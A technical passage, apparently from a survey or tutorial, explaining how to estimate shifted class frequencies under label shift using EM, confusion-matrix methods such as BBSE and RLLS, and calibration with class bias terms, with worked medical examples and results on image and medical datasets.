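A bad starting point can still keep the algorithm from finding the right frequencies. If a class starts with frequency zero, every correction multiplies its probability by zero, so its frequency stays at zero. Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) point out in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, a talk about the method's later history, that putting all inputs in one class is therefore always a fixed point. Redner and Walker (1984), in *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm*, prove that if the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction,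 EM reaches the unique maximum from any start at which all frequencies are positive, such as the source frequencies. Under these conditions, maximising the log-likelihood directly gives the same answer as EM, which settles a question raised in the talk.

Saerens and Decaestecker also mention later work in which EM adjusted the frequencies too far, and they wonder whether to stop it early. Since there are no local maxima, the cause must be inaccurate outputs, too few target inputs or a failure of the label-shift assumption. With two classes, stopping early leaves the estimate closer to the source frequencies, which helps only when the full adjustment would go too far.

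### When the maximum is unique

*Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) shows that, with two classes, the maximum is unique if just one target input is more probable in one class than in the other. This means that the classifier's output for at least one target input must differ from the source frequencies.

With more classes, some combinations of frequencies may be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the medical test is also used on patients with a second disease and flags 45% of them, halfway between the 80% for the first disease and the 10% for healthy people. If 5 patients with the first disease and 5 healthy people replaced 10 patients with the second disease, the expected number of flagged patients would stay the same. The likelihood is then equally high along a line of frequency combinations, and the starting point influences where EM ends up. Garg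 and colleagues show that, with unlimited target data and a calibrated classifier, the likelihood has a single maximum, at the true frequencies, if no class's distribution of outputs is a linear combination of the others'.

The maximum can also lie at the edge of the allowed range. Tasche derives the exact condition for two classes, which in the medical example means that the estimate lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if the test flags between 10% and 80% of patients. If it flags 4 out of 50 patients (8%) in a small clinic, the estimated frequency of disease is zero, and the correction would give even the flagged patients a zero probability of disease.

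### Flat likelihoods and slow convergence

EM can need many rounds when the classes overlap heavily. With two classes, differentiating the update shows that near the maximum each round multiplies the remaining error by about

1 − Var(η) / [q(1 − q)]

where η is the corrected probability of disease and Var(η) is its variance across target patients. If the classifier separates the classes perfectly, η is always 0 or 1, the factor is zero and convergence is almost immediate. If η is nearly the same for everyone, the factor is close to 1. In the medical example it is 0.52, so each round removes about half of the remaining error.

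The same variance determines how sharply the likelihood peaks. Tasche shows that the Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood per input, equals Var(η) / [q²(1 − q)²]. EM therefore converges slowly when the likelihood is flat. Redner and Walker reach the same conclusion for many kinds of mixtures, and call EM's convergence "maddeningly slow" in some simple problems.

With a much weaker test, which flags 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, the factor is 0.991 for the same rise from 10% to 30% sick, and the first round moves the estimate only from 0.1000 to 0.1007. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop there and report almost no shift. For 1,000 patients, the log-likelihood is higher at the true 30% than at 10% by 59 with the original test, but by only 0.8 with the weak one.

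The search can be made faster in several ways. Peters and Walker prove that, with large samples, steps of up to almost twice the usual length still converge once the estimate is close enough. With steps 1.9 times as long, the estimate in the medical example goes 0.219, 0.287, 0.299 in three rounds, while ordinary EM reaches only 0.254. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) recommends solving the likelihood equation directly when there are two classes. For large problems, *A Fast Algorithm for Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Mixture Proportions* (Kim, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2018) reports that modern convex optimisers are much faster and more accurate than EM. Its solver was at least 100 times faster than a leading one on about a million observations and a thousand classes. But the likelihood is just as flat however fast the search is, so the estimate from the weak test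 would remain very uncertain.

### Results on land cover

In the Landsat study, Saerens and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 200 pixels of each type and applied it to the rest of the image. EM converged in five rounds and reduced misclassified pixels from 33.6% to 27.8%, close to the 27.5% achieved using the true frequencies. The best previous model, an ensemble of decision trees, misclassified 32.3%.

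EM estimated the frequencies of common land types well. It put cultivated land at 28.9% of the image, against a true 29.7%, and discontinuous urban areas at 21.1%, against 23.1%. But it put roads at 1.4% when the true figure was 0.7%, which makes their class weight twice as large as it should be.

The improvement came with more errors on rare types. The error rate for discontinuous urban areas fell from 49.2% to 27.5%, but for roads it rose from 32.2% to 75.9%. With the true frequencies it would have been 85.0%. When every error counts equally, the classifier favors common types, because a doubtful pixel is much more likely to belong to one of them. A user who mainly wants to find roads would do better to weight missed roads more heavily.

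The training pixels were selected at random from the same image, so the label-shift assumption held by design. Using a classifier from one map on another, the problem that motivated the work, is harder because the same type of land may look different on the second map.

### Results on artificial and medical data

The two artificial classes on which Saerens and colleagues tried the correction with known frequencies come from a dataset called Ringnorm, and the 2002 paper uses the same experiment to test EM. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained the network on 500 examples of each class and applied it to nine test sets of 1,000 examples, in which the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%. EM never needed more than five rounds. Five of the nine settings show the pattern:

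| True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy with EM | Accuracy with true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

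EM recovered most of the possible gain in accuracy, even where its estimate was several percentage points off. At 50%, where there was no shift to correct, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. The paper recommends testing for a shift before correcting.

In all eight settings with a shift, the EM estimate was too close to 50%, so the error is not just chance. The paper attributes it to a bias in the network from training on equal classes. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation. If a network gave only probabilities of 0 and 1, reweighting could not change them, and EM would return the share of positive predictions. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time in both classes, that share would be 18% when the true share is 10%. With an overconfident network, EM should give an estimate between 10% and 18%, as it did here.

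The confusion-matrix estimate of 18.1% is almost the same as plain counting would give. The paper measured the matrix on the network's own training set, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new data, so the method probably corrected too little. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against confusion matrices measured on held-out data.

In a further test with a true share of 20%, they reduced the training set from 1,000 examples to 100 and the test set from 1,000 to 100. EM overestimated the share by 3.3 points on average, and the confusion-matrix method by 6.6. Small test sets added little bias, but these figures are averages over ten runs, so a single estimate from 100 examples may still be unreliable.

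The paper also uses three medical datasets. For each one, the researchers trained 100 networks on 50 examples per class and removed cases from the test data until 20% belonged to the rarer class:

| Dataset | EM estimate (true share 20%) | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy with EM | Accuracy with true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
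| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

For diabetes and liver disorders, always predicting the common class would be right 80% of the time. Despite gains of 8 to 9 points, the networks did slightly worse than that, even with the true frequencies. A calibrated classifier corrected with the true frequencies cannot do worse on average, because it predicts the rarer class only when that class is more likely than not. The networks' probabilities were therefore probably inaccurate, and no estimate of the class frequencies could have fixed them.

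## How can a confusion matrix give the new frequencies when the probabilities are not calibrated?

The EM algorithm can estimate the new class frequencies badly when the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. A confusion matrix avoids this problem because it records only how often each class receives each prediction. Under label shift these rates are the same in source and target, so we can work out the target's class frequencies from how often the classifier predicts each class there.

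In the medical example, where the test flags 80% of the sick, 10% of the healthy and 31% of all target patients, the share of target patients who are sick is

q = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30

The calculation doesn't use the probability of disease that the classifier gives to a flagged patient, so that probability can be wrong.

### The linear system

A classifier computes its prediction ŷ from the input alone, so label shift leaves the share of class j that receives prediction i unchanged. Adding up over the classes gives the share of the target that receives prediction i:

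q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(j) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i, y = j) w(j)

The second step uses q(j) = p(j) w(j). Let C be the confusion matrix whose entry in row i and column j is p(ŷ = i, y = j), the share of source examples that belong to class j and receive prediction i. Let μ be the vector of prediction shares in the target. Then

C w = μ

With K classes, this is a system of K equations in K unknown weights. In the medical example, 10% of source patients are sick, and the equations are

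0.08 w(sick) + 0.09 w(healthy) = 0.31

0.02 w(sick) + 0.81 w(healthy) = 0.69

The solution is w(sick) = 3 and w(healthy) = 0.778, which gives target frequencies of 30% and 70%. In practice, we estimate C from labelled source examples that the classifier did not train on, and μ by counting its predictions on the target data.

### From screening tests to neural networks

Lipton and colleagues published this method in 2018 as black-box shift estimation (BBSE). After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had developed it earlier, and they trace the idea to a model of diagnostic tests in Gart and Buck's *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966). Epidemiologists call the two-class formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the frequency of positive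 tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gives the formula to correct it.

*Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) brought the formula into machine learning as the "adjusted count". Forman wanted to track quantities such as the number of news articles about terrorism each month. Tuning the classifier until its false positives and false negatives cancel out is unreliable for this purpose, because whether they cancel depends on the class frequencies, which are unknown. For example, the medical test misses 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, so its errors cancel only if exactly a third of patients are sick.

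On 21 text-classification tasks, with 200 positive training examples, the adjusted count was competitive with Forman's preferred method, which fits the whole distribution of classifier scores and was off by about 2 percentage points on average. With only 10 positives, the preferred method was off by about 6 points and the adjusted count did much worse. Ten positives are very few both for training a classifier and for measuring how many positives it finds.

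Moreo describes BBSE as a rediscovery of the adjusted count. Lipton and colleagues added a proof that the estimate converges to the true weights, a bound on its error, and experiments with neural networks on images.

### Hard and soft confusion matrices

A *hard* confusion matrix counts each input under its most probable class. A *soft* one uses the whole vector of probabilities. Its entry in row i and column j is the sum of the outputs for class i over the source examples of class j, divided by the total number of source examples. For the soft version, the vector μ holds the average outputs on the target. The same equations apply because label shift leaves the average output within each class unchanged. Quantification researchers call the soft version "probabilistic adjusted classify and count".

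The hard matrix fails if the classifier never predicts some class. In the medical example, a calibrated classifier outputs a disease probability of 0.471 for flagged patients and 0.024 for the others, so "healthy" is always the most probable class. The row for "sick" predictions contains only zeros, and the equations have no unique solution. The soft matrix uses the average output for disease, which is 0.381 among the sick, 0.069 among the healthy and 0.163 in the target. These averages again give a disease frequency of 30% in the target.

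The soft version doesn't need calibrated outputs either. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 for flagged patients and 0.3 for everyone else. The average output is 0.78 among the sick, 0.36 among the healthy and 0.486 in the target, so the estimated frequency of sick patients in the target is still (0.486 − 0.36)/(0.78 − 0.36) = 0.30. EM with these outputs and the source frequency of 10% would estimate that every target patient is sick, because every output is above 10%.

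### Three assumptions

BBSE needs the label-shift assumption, source examples of every class in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. Invertibility means that no class's column is a linear combination of the others, so different class frequencies always lead to different frequencies of predicted classes. Unlike the label-shift assumption, invertibility can be checked on labelled source data.

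Lipton and colleagues suggest that the matrix is invertible if the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for members of any other class. This is not quite enough. Suppose that a classifier for four classes makes these predictions:

| Prediction | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
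| 4 | 25% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

Each row's highest rate is on the diagonal, as the condition requires. But an equal mix of classes 1 and 3 and an equal mix of classes 2 and 4 both produce each prediction 25% of the time, so we cannot use the predictions to tell the two mixes apart. A safer condition is that the classifier is right for more than half of the examples in each class, which guarantees that the matrix is invertible.

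### The error bound

With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples and K classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + K log m / m)

where ŵ is the estimate, c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C.

The first term in the brackets comes from sampling noise in the confusion matrix, and the second from noise in the target predictions. More target data reduce only the second term, so even a large unlabelled set cannot make up for a poorly measured matrix. The factor ‖w‖² appears because the equations multiply each error in the matrix by a class weight, so large weights make the estimate less accurate. If developers can choose how many examples of each class to label and know nothing about the target, Lipton and colleagues advise them to label an equal number of each.

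The singular value σ measures how strongly the prediction shares respond to a change in the weights. If the weights change by a vector of length 1, the shares change by a vector of length at least σ. Solving the equations for the weights can therefore magnify noise in the shares by up to 1/σ. σ can be no larger than the frequency of the rarest source class, and a perfect classifier reaches that limit. In the medical example, σ would be 0.10 for a perfect test and is 0.077 for the actual one. Since σ can be estimated from source data alone, Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ.

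The bound is more useful for showing what affects the error than for planning a study, because it holds only if n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ². In the medical example, that means about 160,000 labelled patients, although the method works with far fewer.

### How a weak test magnifies noise

Suppose that a much weaker test flags 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy. If 30% of target patients are sick, it should flag 48% of them, and (0.48 − 0.45)/(0.55 − 0.45) correctly gives 30%. But the division by 0.10 also multiplies any random error in the 48% by ten. The table shows the estimates from 1,000 target patients when the number of flagged patients differs from the expected number by chance:

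| Number flagged, relative to expected | Estimate from original test | Estimate from weak test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 fewer | 25.7% | 0% |
| 15 fewer | 27.9% | 15% |
| As expected | 30% | 30% |
| 15 more | 32.1% | 45% |
| 30 more | 34.3% | 60% |

For both tests, a typical chance deviation is about 15 patients. If the two flagging rates are known exactly, the standard error of the estimated frequency is

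√(μ(1 − μ)/m) / (difference between the two flagging rates)

where μ is now the share of target patients flagged. This gives 2.1 percentage points for the original test and 15.8 for the weak one. The weak test would need about 57 times as many patients to be equally precise.

Errors in the flagging rates matter too. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

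About 80% of the variance comes from the 32 uninfected women in the validation study. With no false positives among them, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been −1.0%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) also warn that prevalence estimates for rare diseases can be highly sensitive to uncertainty about a test's error rates. When nearly everyone is healthy, even a low false positive rate can produce as many positive tests as the disease does.

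### Negative weights and near-singular matrices

The equations can give negative frequencies, and therefore negative weights. For the small clinic where the original test flags 4 of 50 patients, the estimated frequency of disease is (0.08 − 0.10)/0.70, or −2.9%. Forman limits the estimate to the range from 0 to 100%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, because they retrain the classifier on weighted examples and a negative weight would reward mistakes on that class. Replacing a negative frequency with zero raises the total above 100%, here to 102.9%, so the frequencies then need rescaling.

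A small negative estimate may just be noise, but a large one may be a sign that the confusion matrix doesn't apply to the target. Clipping the estimate to zero hides that sign. Edwards and colleagues note that impossible estimates can arise when the validation data do not carry over to the population under study.

If the smallest singular value is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm of Lipton and colleagues sets every weight to 1, so it makes no correction. They also suggest using the pseudo-inverse, which picks the shortest of the weight vectors that best fit the equations. But the shortest vector isn't necessarily the closest to "no shift", where every weight is 1.

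They also suggest merging classes that the classifier cannot tell apart. This loses the separate frequencies of those classes but should allow accurate estimates for the others. However, merging is safe only if the classifier makes each prediction at similar rates for the merged classes, or if those classes keep the same proportions to each other. Suppose that two diseases are equally common in the source, and that the test flags 80% of patients with the first, 45% of patients with the second and 10% of healthy patients. In the source, it therefore flags 62.5% of the merged "sick" class. If 30% of target patients have the first disease and nobody has the second, the test flags 31% of patients, and the estimated frequency of the sick class is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.625 − 0.10), or 40% instead of 30%.

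### Shrinking the weights towards 1

Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, replace the all-or-nothing threshold with a penalty. Their method, RLLS, estimates the size of the shift, θ = w − 1, by minimising

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where b is the difference between the prediction shares in the target and in the source. The first term measures how badly the shift θ explains the change in predictions, and the second penalises large shifts. In the theory, Δ is an upper limit on the error in the estimated confusion matrix. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark that uses RLLS as its default way to estimate class frequencies, writes the same objective in terms of w, with a penalty on ‖w − 1‖.

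The norms are not squared, because a squared penalty could shrink large shifts too much. As a result, the penalty has no effect if Δ is smaller than σ, the smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. Moving θ a distance d away from the BBSE solution raises the first term by at least σd and lowers the penalty by at most Δd, so the BBSE solution remains the best. RLLS differs from BBSE only when the matrix is so close to singular that σ ≤ Δ, or when an extra constraint rules out negative weights.

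In a second step, RLLS sets the weights to 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 ignores the estimated shift and a value of 1 accepts it fully. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues recommend λ = 1 if

m ≥ 1 / [θ²_max (σ − 1/√n)²]

and λ = 0 otherwise, where θ_max is the largest shift the user wants to guard against. With 10,000 labelled source patients and a shift as large as the one in the medical example, this requires about 55 target patients for the original test, but about 15,000 for the weak one.

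Their error bound for θ has no minimum sample size, unlike the bound for BBSE, and they calculate that it is tighter by a factor of K. It also grows with the size of the shift, ‖w − 1‖, rather than with ‖w‖, which is large even when the class frequencies haven't changed. The two methods often give the same estimate, though, so a tighter bound doesn't always mean a better estimate.

### Experiments on images

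In 2018, Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network on half of the labelled data and used the other half for the confusion matrix. They drew the target frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven they are. An α of 0.1 gives large shifts, and an α of 10 gives small ones.

They compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which looks for class weights that make the reweighted source images resemble the target images as a whole, without first reducing each image to a prediction. BBSE's error fell faster as the datasets grew. Kernel mean matching also has to invert a matrix with one row per example, and it could handle at most about 8,000 examples, while BBSE inverts only a 10 × 10 matrix. BBSE did worse on extremely small datasets because it had to set aside half of the labelled data.

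Lipton and colleagues suggest that with plenty of data, reusing the training examples for the confusion matrix might add only a small bias. That seems risky for large networks, which may make hardly any errors on their own training data.

Kernel mean matching was not feasible on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Lipton and colleagues report higher accuracy on this dataset after retraining with the estimated weights than without them. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how close the weights were to the true ones. Neither the 2018 paper nor the RLLS paper compared its method with EM.

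Azizzadenesheli and colleagues compared RLLS with BBSE on the same two collections. They report that, with large target samples and large shifts, RLLS's weight errors were up to ten times smaller than the baselines' and its accuracy was up to 20% higher. In an MNIST experiment with 1,000 source images, ignoring the estimated weights worked best with very few target images. A partial correction worked best with 10 to 500, and a full correction with more than 1,000. They caution that in some cases a classifier trained without weights beat both methods.

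Alexandari and colleagues later compared hard and soft versions of both methods. The table gives the median squared error of the weights in some of their hardest settings, using uncalibrated outputs:

| Dataset | Labelled examples | BBSE, hard | BBSE, soft | RLLS, hard | RLLS, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0031 | 0.0041 | 0.0032 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7,000 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
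| Diabetic eye disease | 500 | 1.84 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

The soft matrix was better in every row, probably because it distinguishes confident predictions from uncertain ones. The penalty made little difference on CIFAR-10 but helped considerably on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100, each class makes up about 1% of the source, so σ cannot be much above 0.01 even for a perfect classifier, which makes the penalty more likely to take effect. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues may have found larger gains on CIFAR-10 because their classifier was weaker. It was a two-layer network that they sometimes trained on very uneven classes.

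### Correct frequencies, wrong probabilities

Correct class weights don't fix badly calibrated probabilities. BBSE still finds the correct weights, 3 and 0.778, for the classifier that outputs 0.9 for flagged patients and 0.3 for the others. But applying them with Bayes' rule turns 0.9 into 0.97 and 0.3 into 0.62, when the correct target probabilities are 0.774 and 0.087. Before the correction, choosing the more probable class was right for 87% of target patients. Afterwards, this rule labels every patient sick and is right for only 30%.

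Alexandari and colleagues also found that, in practice, combining BBSE or RLLS weights with uncalibrated probabilities sometimes lowered accuracy. They left those results out of their comparison so that readers would not attribute the drop to the weights.

The confusion matrix can also be used to calibrate the classifier, though crudely. Garg and colleagues point out that replacing each output with the class frequencies among source examples that received the same prediction always gives a calibrated classifier. For flagged patients, this gives a probability of 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 0.471, which the weights correctly change to 0.774. But all inputs with the same predicted class then get the same probabilities, however much the classifier's original outputs differed.

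## Why does calibration with class bias terms make such a strong baseline?

The EM algorithm can give very inaccurate results when a classifier's probabilities are miscalibrated. Using a confusion matrix can give the right class frequencies but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Alexandari and colleagues address both problems by calibrating the classifier on held-out source data and then running EM. The calibration method matters a great deal. In one of their hardest tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary temperature scaling barely helped EM, but adding a fitted constant for each class cut the squared error of the class weights by a factor of about 30. These constants make the classifier's average probability for each class match that class's frequency.

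### Four ways to adjust the logits

All four methods that Alexandari and colleagues compare replace each logit zᵢ with a simple function of itself and then apply softmax. With K classes, they are:

| Method | New logit for class i | Fitted parameters | With 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | zᵢ/T | 1 | 1 |
| No-bias vector scaling (NBVS) | Wᵢzᵢ | K | 10 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) | zᵢ/T + bᵢ | K + 1 | 11 |
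| Vector scaling | Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ | 2K | 20 |

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The bias bᵢ raises or lowers the probability of class i for every input. Adding the same constant to all the biases doesn't change the probabilities, so BCTS has K free parameters and vector scaling has 2K − 1. Developers fit the parameters by minimising the negative log likelihood (NLL) on held-out source examples. With two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling, an older method that fits a logistic regression to the classifier's score.

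The correction for label shift adds log w(i) to the logit of each class i, and a class bias term likewise adds a constant to each logit. BCTS can therefore undo a difference in class frequencies between the training data and the calibration data. But biases alone may not be enough. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) uses full vector scaling on CIFAR-10 because the network's probabilities there are miscalibrated even without a shift.

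More flexible methods need more data to avoid overfitting. Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones, which takes K² + K parameters for K classes, or 10,100 for 100 classes. Guo and colleagues found that it raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 25.5%. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) reduced this overfitting by penalising the biases and the terms that mix classes. With the penalty, matrix scaling often beat temperature scaling, even with 100 classes.

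### What a single temperature cannot fix

Suppose a developer trains the medical classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so that it outputs 0.889 for flagged patients and 0.182 for the others. The developer then calibrates it on source patients, of whom 10% are sick:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Average probability of disease | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 0.889 | 0.182 | 30% | 83% |
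| Temperature scaling (T = 0.87) | 0.916 | 0.150 | 28% | 86% |
| BCTS | 0.471 | 0.024 | 10% | 90% |

Before calibration, the predicted class is correct for 89% of these patients. Temperature scaling leaves the predicted classes unchanged and brings the average confidence closer to 89%, but the average predicted probability of disease is still almost three times too high. The correct probability for flagged patients is below one half, and no temperature can move their output below that threshold. BCTS corrects the outputs for both flagged and unflagged patients by subtracting 2.20 from the log odds of disease.

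The difference follows from the conditions that hold when the NLL is at its minimum. Its derivative with respect to a bias bᵢ is the average probability of class i minus the share of calibration examples in that class:

∂NLL/∂bᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ p̂(i|xₖ) − nᵢ/n

where nᵢ is the number of examples of class i. At the minimum this is zero for every class, so the average probabilities match the class frequencies exactly on the calibration data. Temperature scaling has only one such condition. Guo and colleagues show that the fitted temperature makes the average logit of the true class equal to the average of all logits, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This single equation pools all the classes, so an error in one class can offset an error in another.

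The same thing happens in real networks. Kull and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested its calibration at the 1% significance level. The test did not reject the hypothesis that the network's confidence was calibrated (p = 0.017), but it did reject classwise calibration (p < 0.0001). For one class, the probabilities were systematically wrong in every bin.

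### Which source frequencies to use

EM divides by the source class frequencies. Alexandari and colleagues estimate these by averaging the classifier's calibrated probabilities over the held-out source examples, rather than by counting labels. The two estimates agree if the average probabilities are right, but otherwise counting labels can make EM estimate a shift where there is none.

Their Lemma A makes this precise. Let r(i) be the source frequencies that EM uses. With no shift and unlimited data, EM returns these same frequencies if and only if, for every class i,

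r(i) = average of p̂(i|x) over the source

To prove it, we start EM at q(i) = r(i). Every ratio q(i)/r(i) is 1, so the correction step leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. The averaging step then gives the average of p̂(i|x) over the target, which equals its average over the source because there is no shift. If r(i) equals this average for every class, EM stays at r. If r(i) differs from it for some class, the first round moves the estimate away from r. EM cannot converge back to r, because repeating a continuous update can only converge to a point that the update leaves unchanged.

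In the medical example, temperature scaling gives outputs of 91.6% and 15.0%. Both are above the labelled disease frequency of 10%, so EM with 10% as the source frequency would estimate that every patient is sick, even without a shift. If EM uses the average output of 28% instead, it correctly finds no shift.

The lemma doesn't guarantee a correct estimate under label shift. If 30% of target patients are sick, EM with the average output gives weights of 1.93 for the sick and 0.64 for the healthy, but the true weights are 3 and 0.778. The predicted classes are still right for 87% of patients, compared with 30% if EM labels everyone sick. After BCTS, both ways of choosing the source frequencies give the correct weights.

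A mismatch between a class's average predicted probability and its labelled frequency does the most harm when the labelled frequency is small, because EM divides by that frequency to get the class's weight. Suppose a class has a labelled frequency of 1% and an average probability of 2%. Even without any shift, the first round of EM gives it a weight of 2, and the next round uses that weight to raise its probabilities further. For a class with a labelled frequency of 50% and an average probability of 51%, the first weight is only 1.02. Alexandari and colleagues conjecture that this division explains why maximum likelihood is so sensitive to systematic bias.

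### The recipe

The full method has four steps:

1. Calibrate the classifier on held-out labelled source examples, using BCTS or vector scaling.
2. Average the calibrated probabilities over these examples to get the source frequencies.
3. Calibrate the classifier's outputs on the target inputs in the same way, and use EM or another convex optimiser to find the most likely target frequencies.
4. Divide the target frequencies by the source frequencies to get the class weights, and correct each target probability with Bayes' rule.

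The method doesn't require retraining the network or tuning a penalty. It needs held-out labelled data, but so do BBSE and RLLS.

### How the 2020 experiments worked

Alexandari and colleagues tested the recipe on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of retinal photographs. For the first three, they held out 10,000 training images. In each trial, they used n of these to calibrate the classifier and estimate the source frequencies and confusion matrices, and drew n test images as the target. The value of n ranged from 2,000 to 8,000 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and from 7,000 to 10,000 for CIFAR-100. They ran 100 trials per setting. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these were ten trials on each of ten networks with different random starting points.

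The experiments used two kinds of shift, both created by resampling the test images. One was the Dirichlet shift from the earlier BBSE experiments, with α set to 0.1 (the largest shifts), 1 or 10. The other was a single-class shift, used on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which the fourth class made up 1% or 90% of the target data and the other nine classes shared the rest equally.

The retinal photographs come from a competition on detecting diabetic eye disease. Each has a grade from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most severe), and 73% are healthy. The researchers took an existing network and repeatedly split 3,514 labelled photographs into a calibration set of 500, 1,000 or 1,500 and a test set. They then resampled the test set so that 50% or 90% of the photographs were healthy, keeping the four disease grades in the same proportions to each other.

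### Errors in the class weights

The table gives the median squared error of the weights under the largest Dirichlet shift (α = 0.1), and for the retinal photographs when 90% of them are healthy. Each column uses the largest n.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM, uncalibrated | 0.00227 | 0.00795 | 1.716 | 0.0567 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.00189 | 0.00693 | 0.305 | 0.0527 |
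| EM, NBVS | 0.00085 | 0.00075 | 0.143 | 0.0800 |
| EM, BCTS | 0.00040 | 0.00022 | 0.116 | 0.0104 |
| EM, vector scaling | 0.00035 | 0.00020 | 0.086 | 0.0095 |
| RLLS, soft, uncalibrated | 0.00211 | 0.00090 | 0.288 | 0.0235 |
| RLLS, soft, BCTS | 0.00213 | 0.00093 | 0.236 | 0.0225 |

On CIFAR-10, EM with BCTS had a squared error of 0.00022, which is a typical error of about 0.015 per weight, compared with 0.03 for uncalibrated RLLS and 0.08 for EM after temperature scaling. Without calibration, EM was worse than RLLS in all four columns, so a comparison without calibration would have favoured RLLS, the confusion-matrix method. Calibration made little difference to RLLS, except on CIFAR-100.

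On CIFAR-10, the average probabilities were significantly closer to the true class frequencies after BCTS or vector scaling than after temperature scaling or NBVS. However, NBVS still removed most of EM's error on CIFAR-10, so wrong averages cannot be the whole explanation. Scaling each class separately also helps, at least on some datasets, though NBVS made the estimate worse on the retinal photographs.

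Large single-class shifts gave similar results. With the fourth class at 90% of CIFAR-10 and n = 8,000, the squared error of EM was 0.038 without calibration, 0.042 after temperature scaling and 0.0007 after BCTS, while that of uncalibrated RLLS was 0.0049. With the fourth class at 1%, RLLS and EM with BCTS had almost equal errors, at 0.00040 and 0.00036. Their errors were also equal under the smallest Dirichlet shift on CIFAR-10.

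Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 simulated datasets for each shift size. EM with BCTS had lower errors than BBSE and RLLS throughout. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* also found that RLLS beat EM when the classifier was uncalibrated or only temperature-scaled. After BCTS, a newer method did best.

### Gains in accuracy

Better weights usually meant more correct predictions, but the differences in accuracy were smaller. Under the largest Dirichlet shift on CIFAR-10, with n = 8,000, EM raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points without calibration, 5.5 after temperature scaling and 5.8 after BCTS. On the retinal photographs, with 90% healthy and n = 1,500, the gains were 1.6, 2.1 and 3.7 points.

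On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved accuracy as much as BCTS did. Under the largest shift, both raised it by 24 to 25 points, compared with 14 for uncalibrated EM. These figures are hard to interpret because the reported gain was still about 21 points under the smallest shift, where a typical class became only about 30% more or less common. On CIFAR-10, a shift of the same size gave a gain of 0.8 points. CIFAR-100 is harder, which leaves more uncertain images for the correction to change, but something other than the class frequencies may also have contributed to such a large difference.

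### Counting labels after temperature scaling

The retinal photographs show how much the choice of source frequencies can matter. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with n = 1,500:

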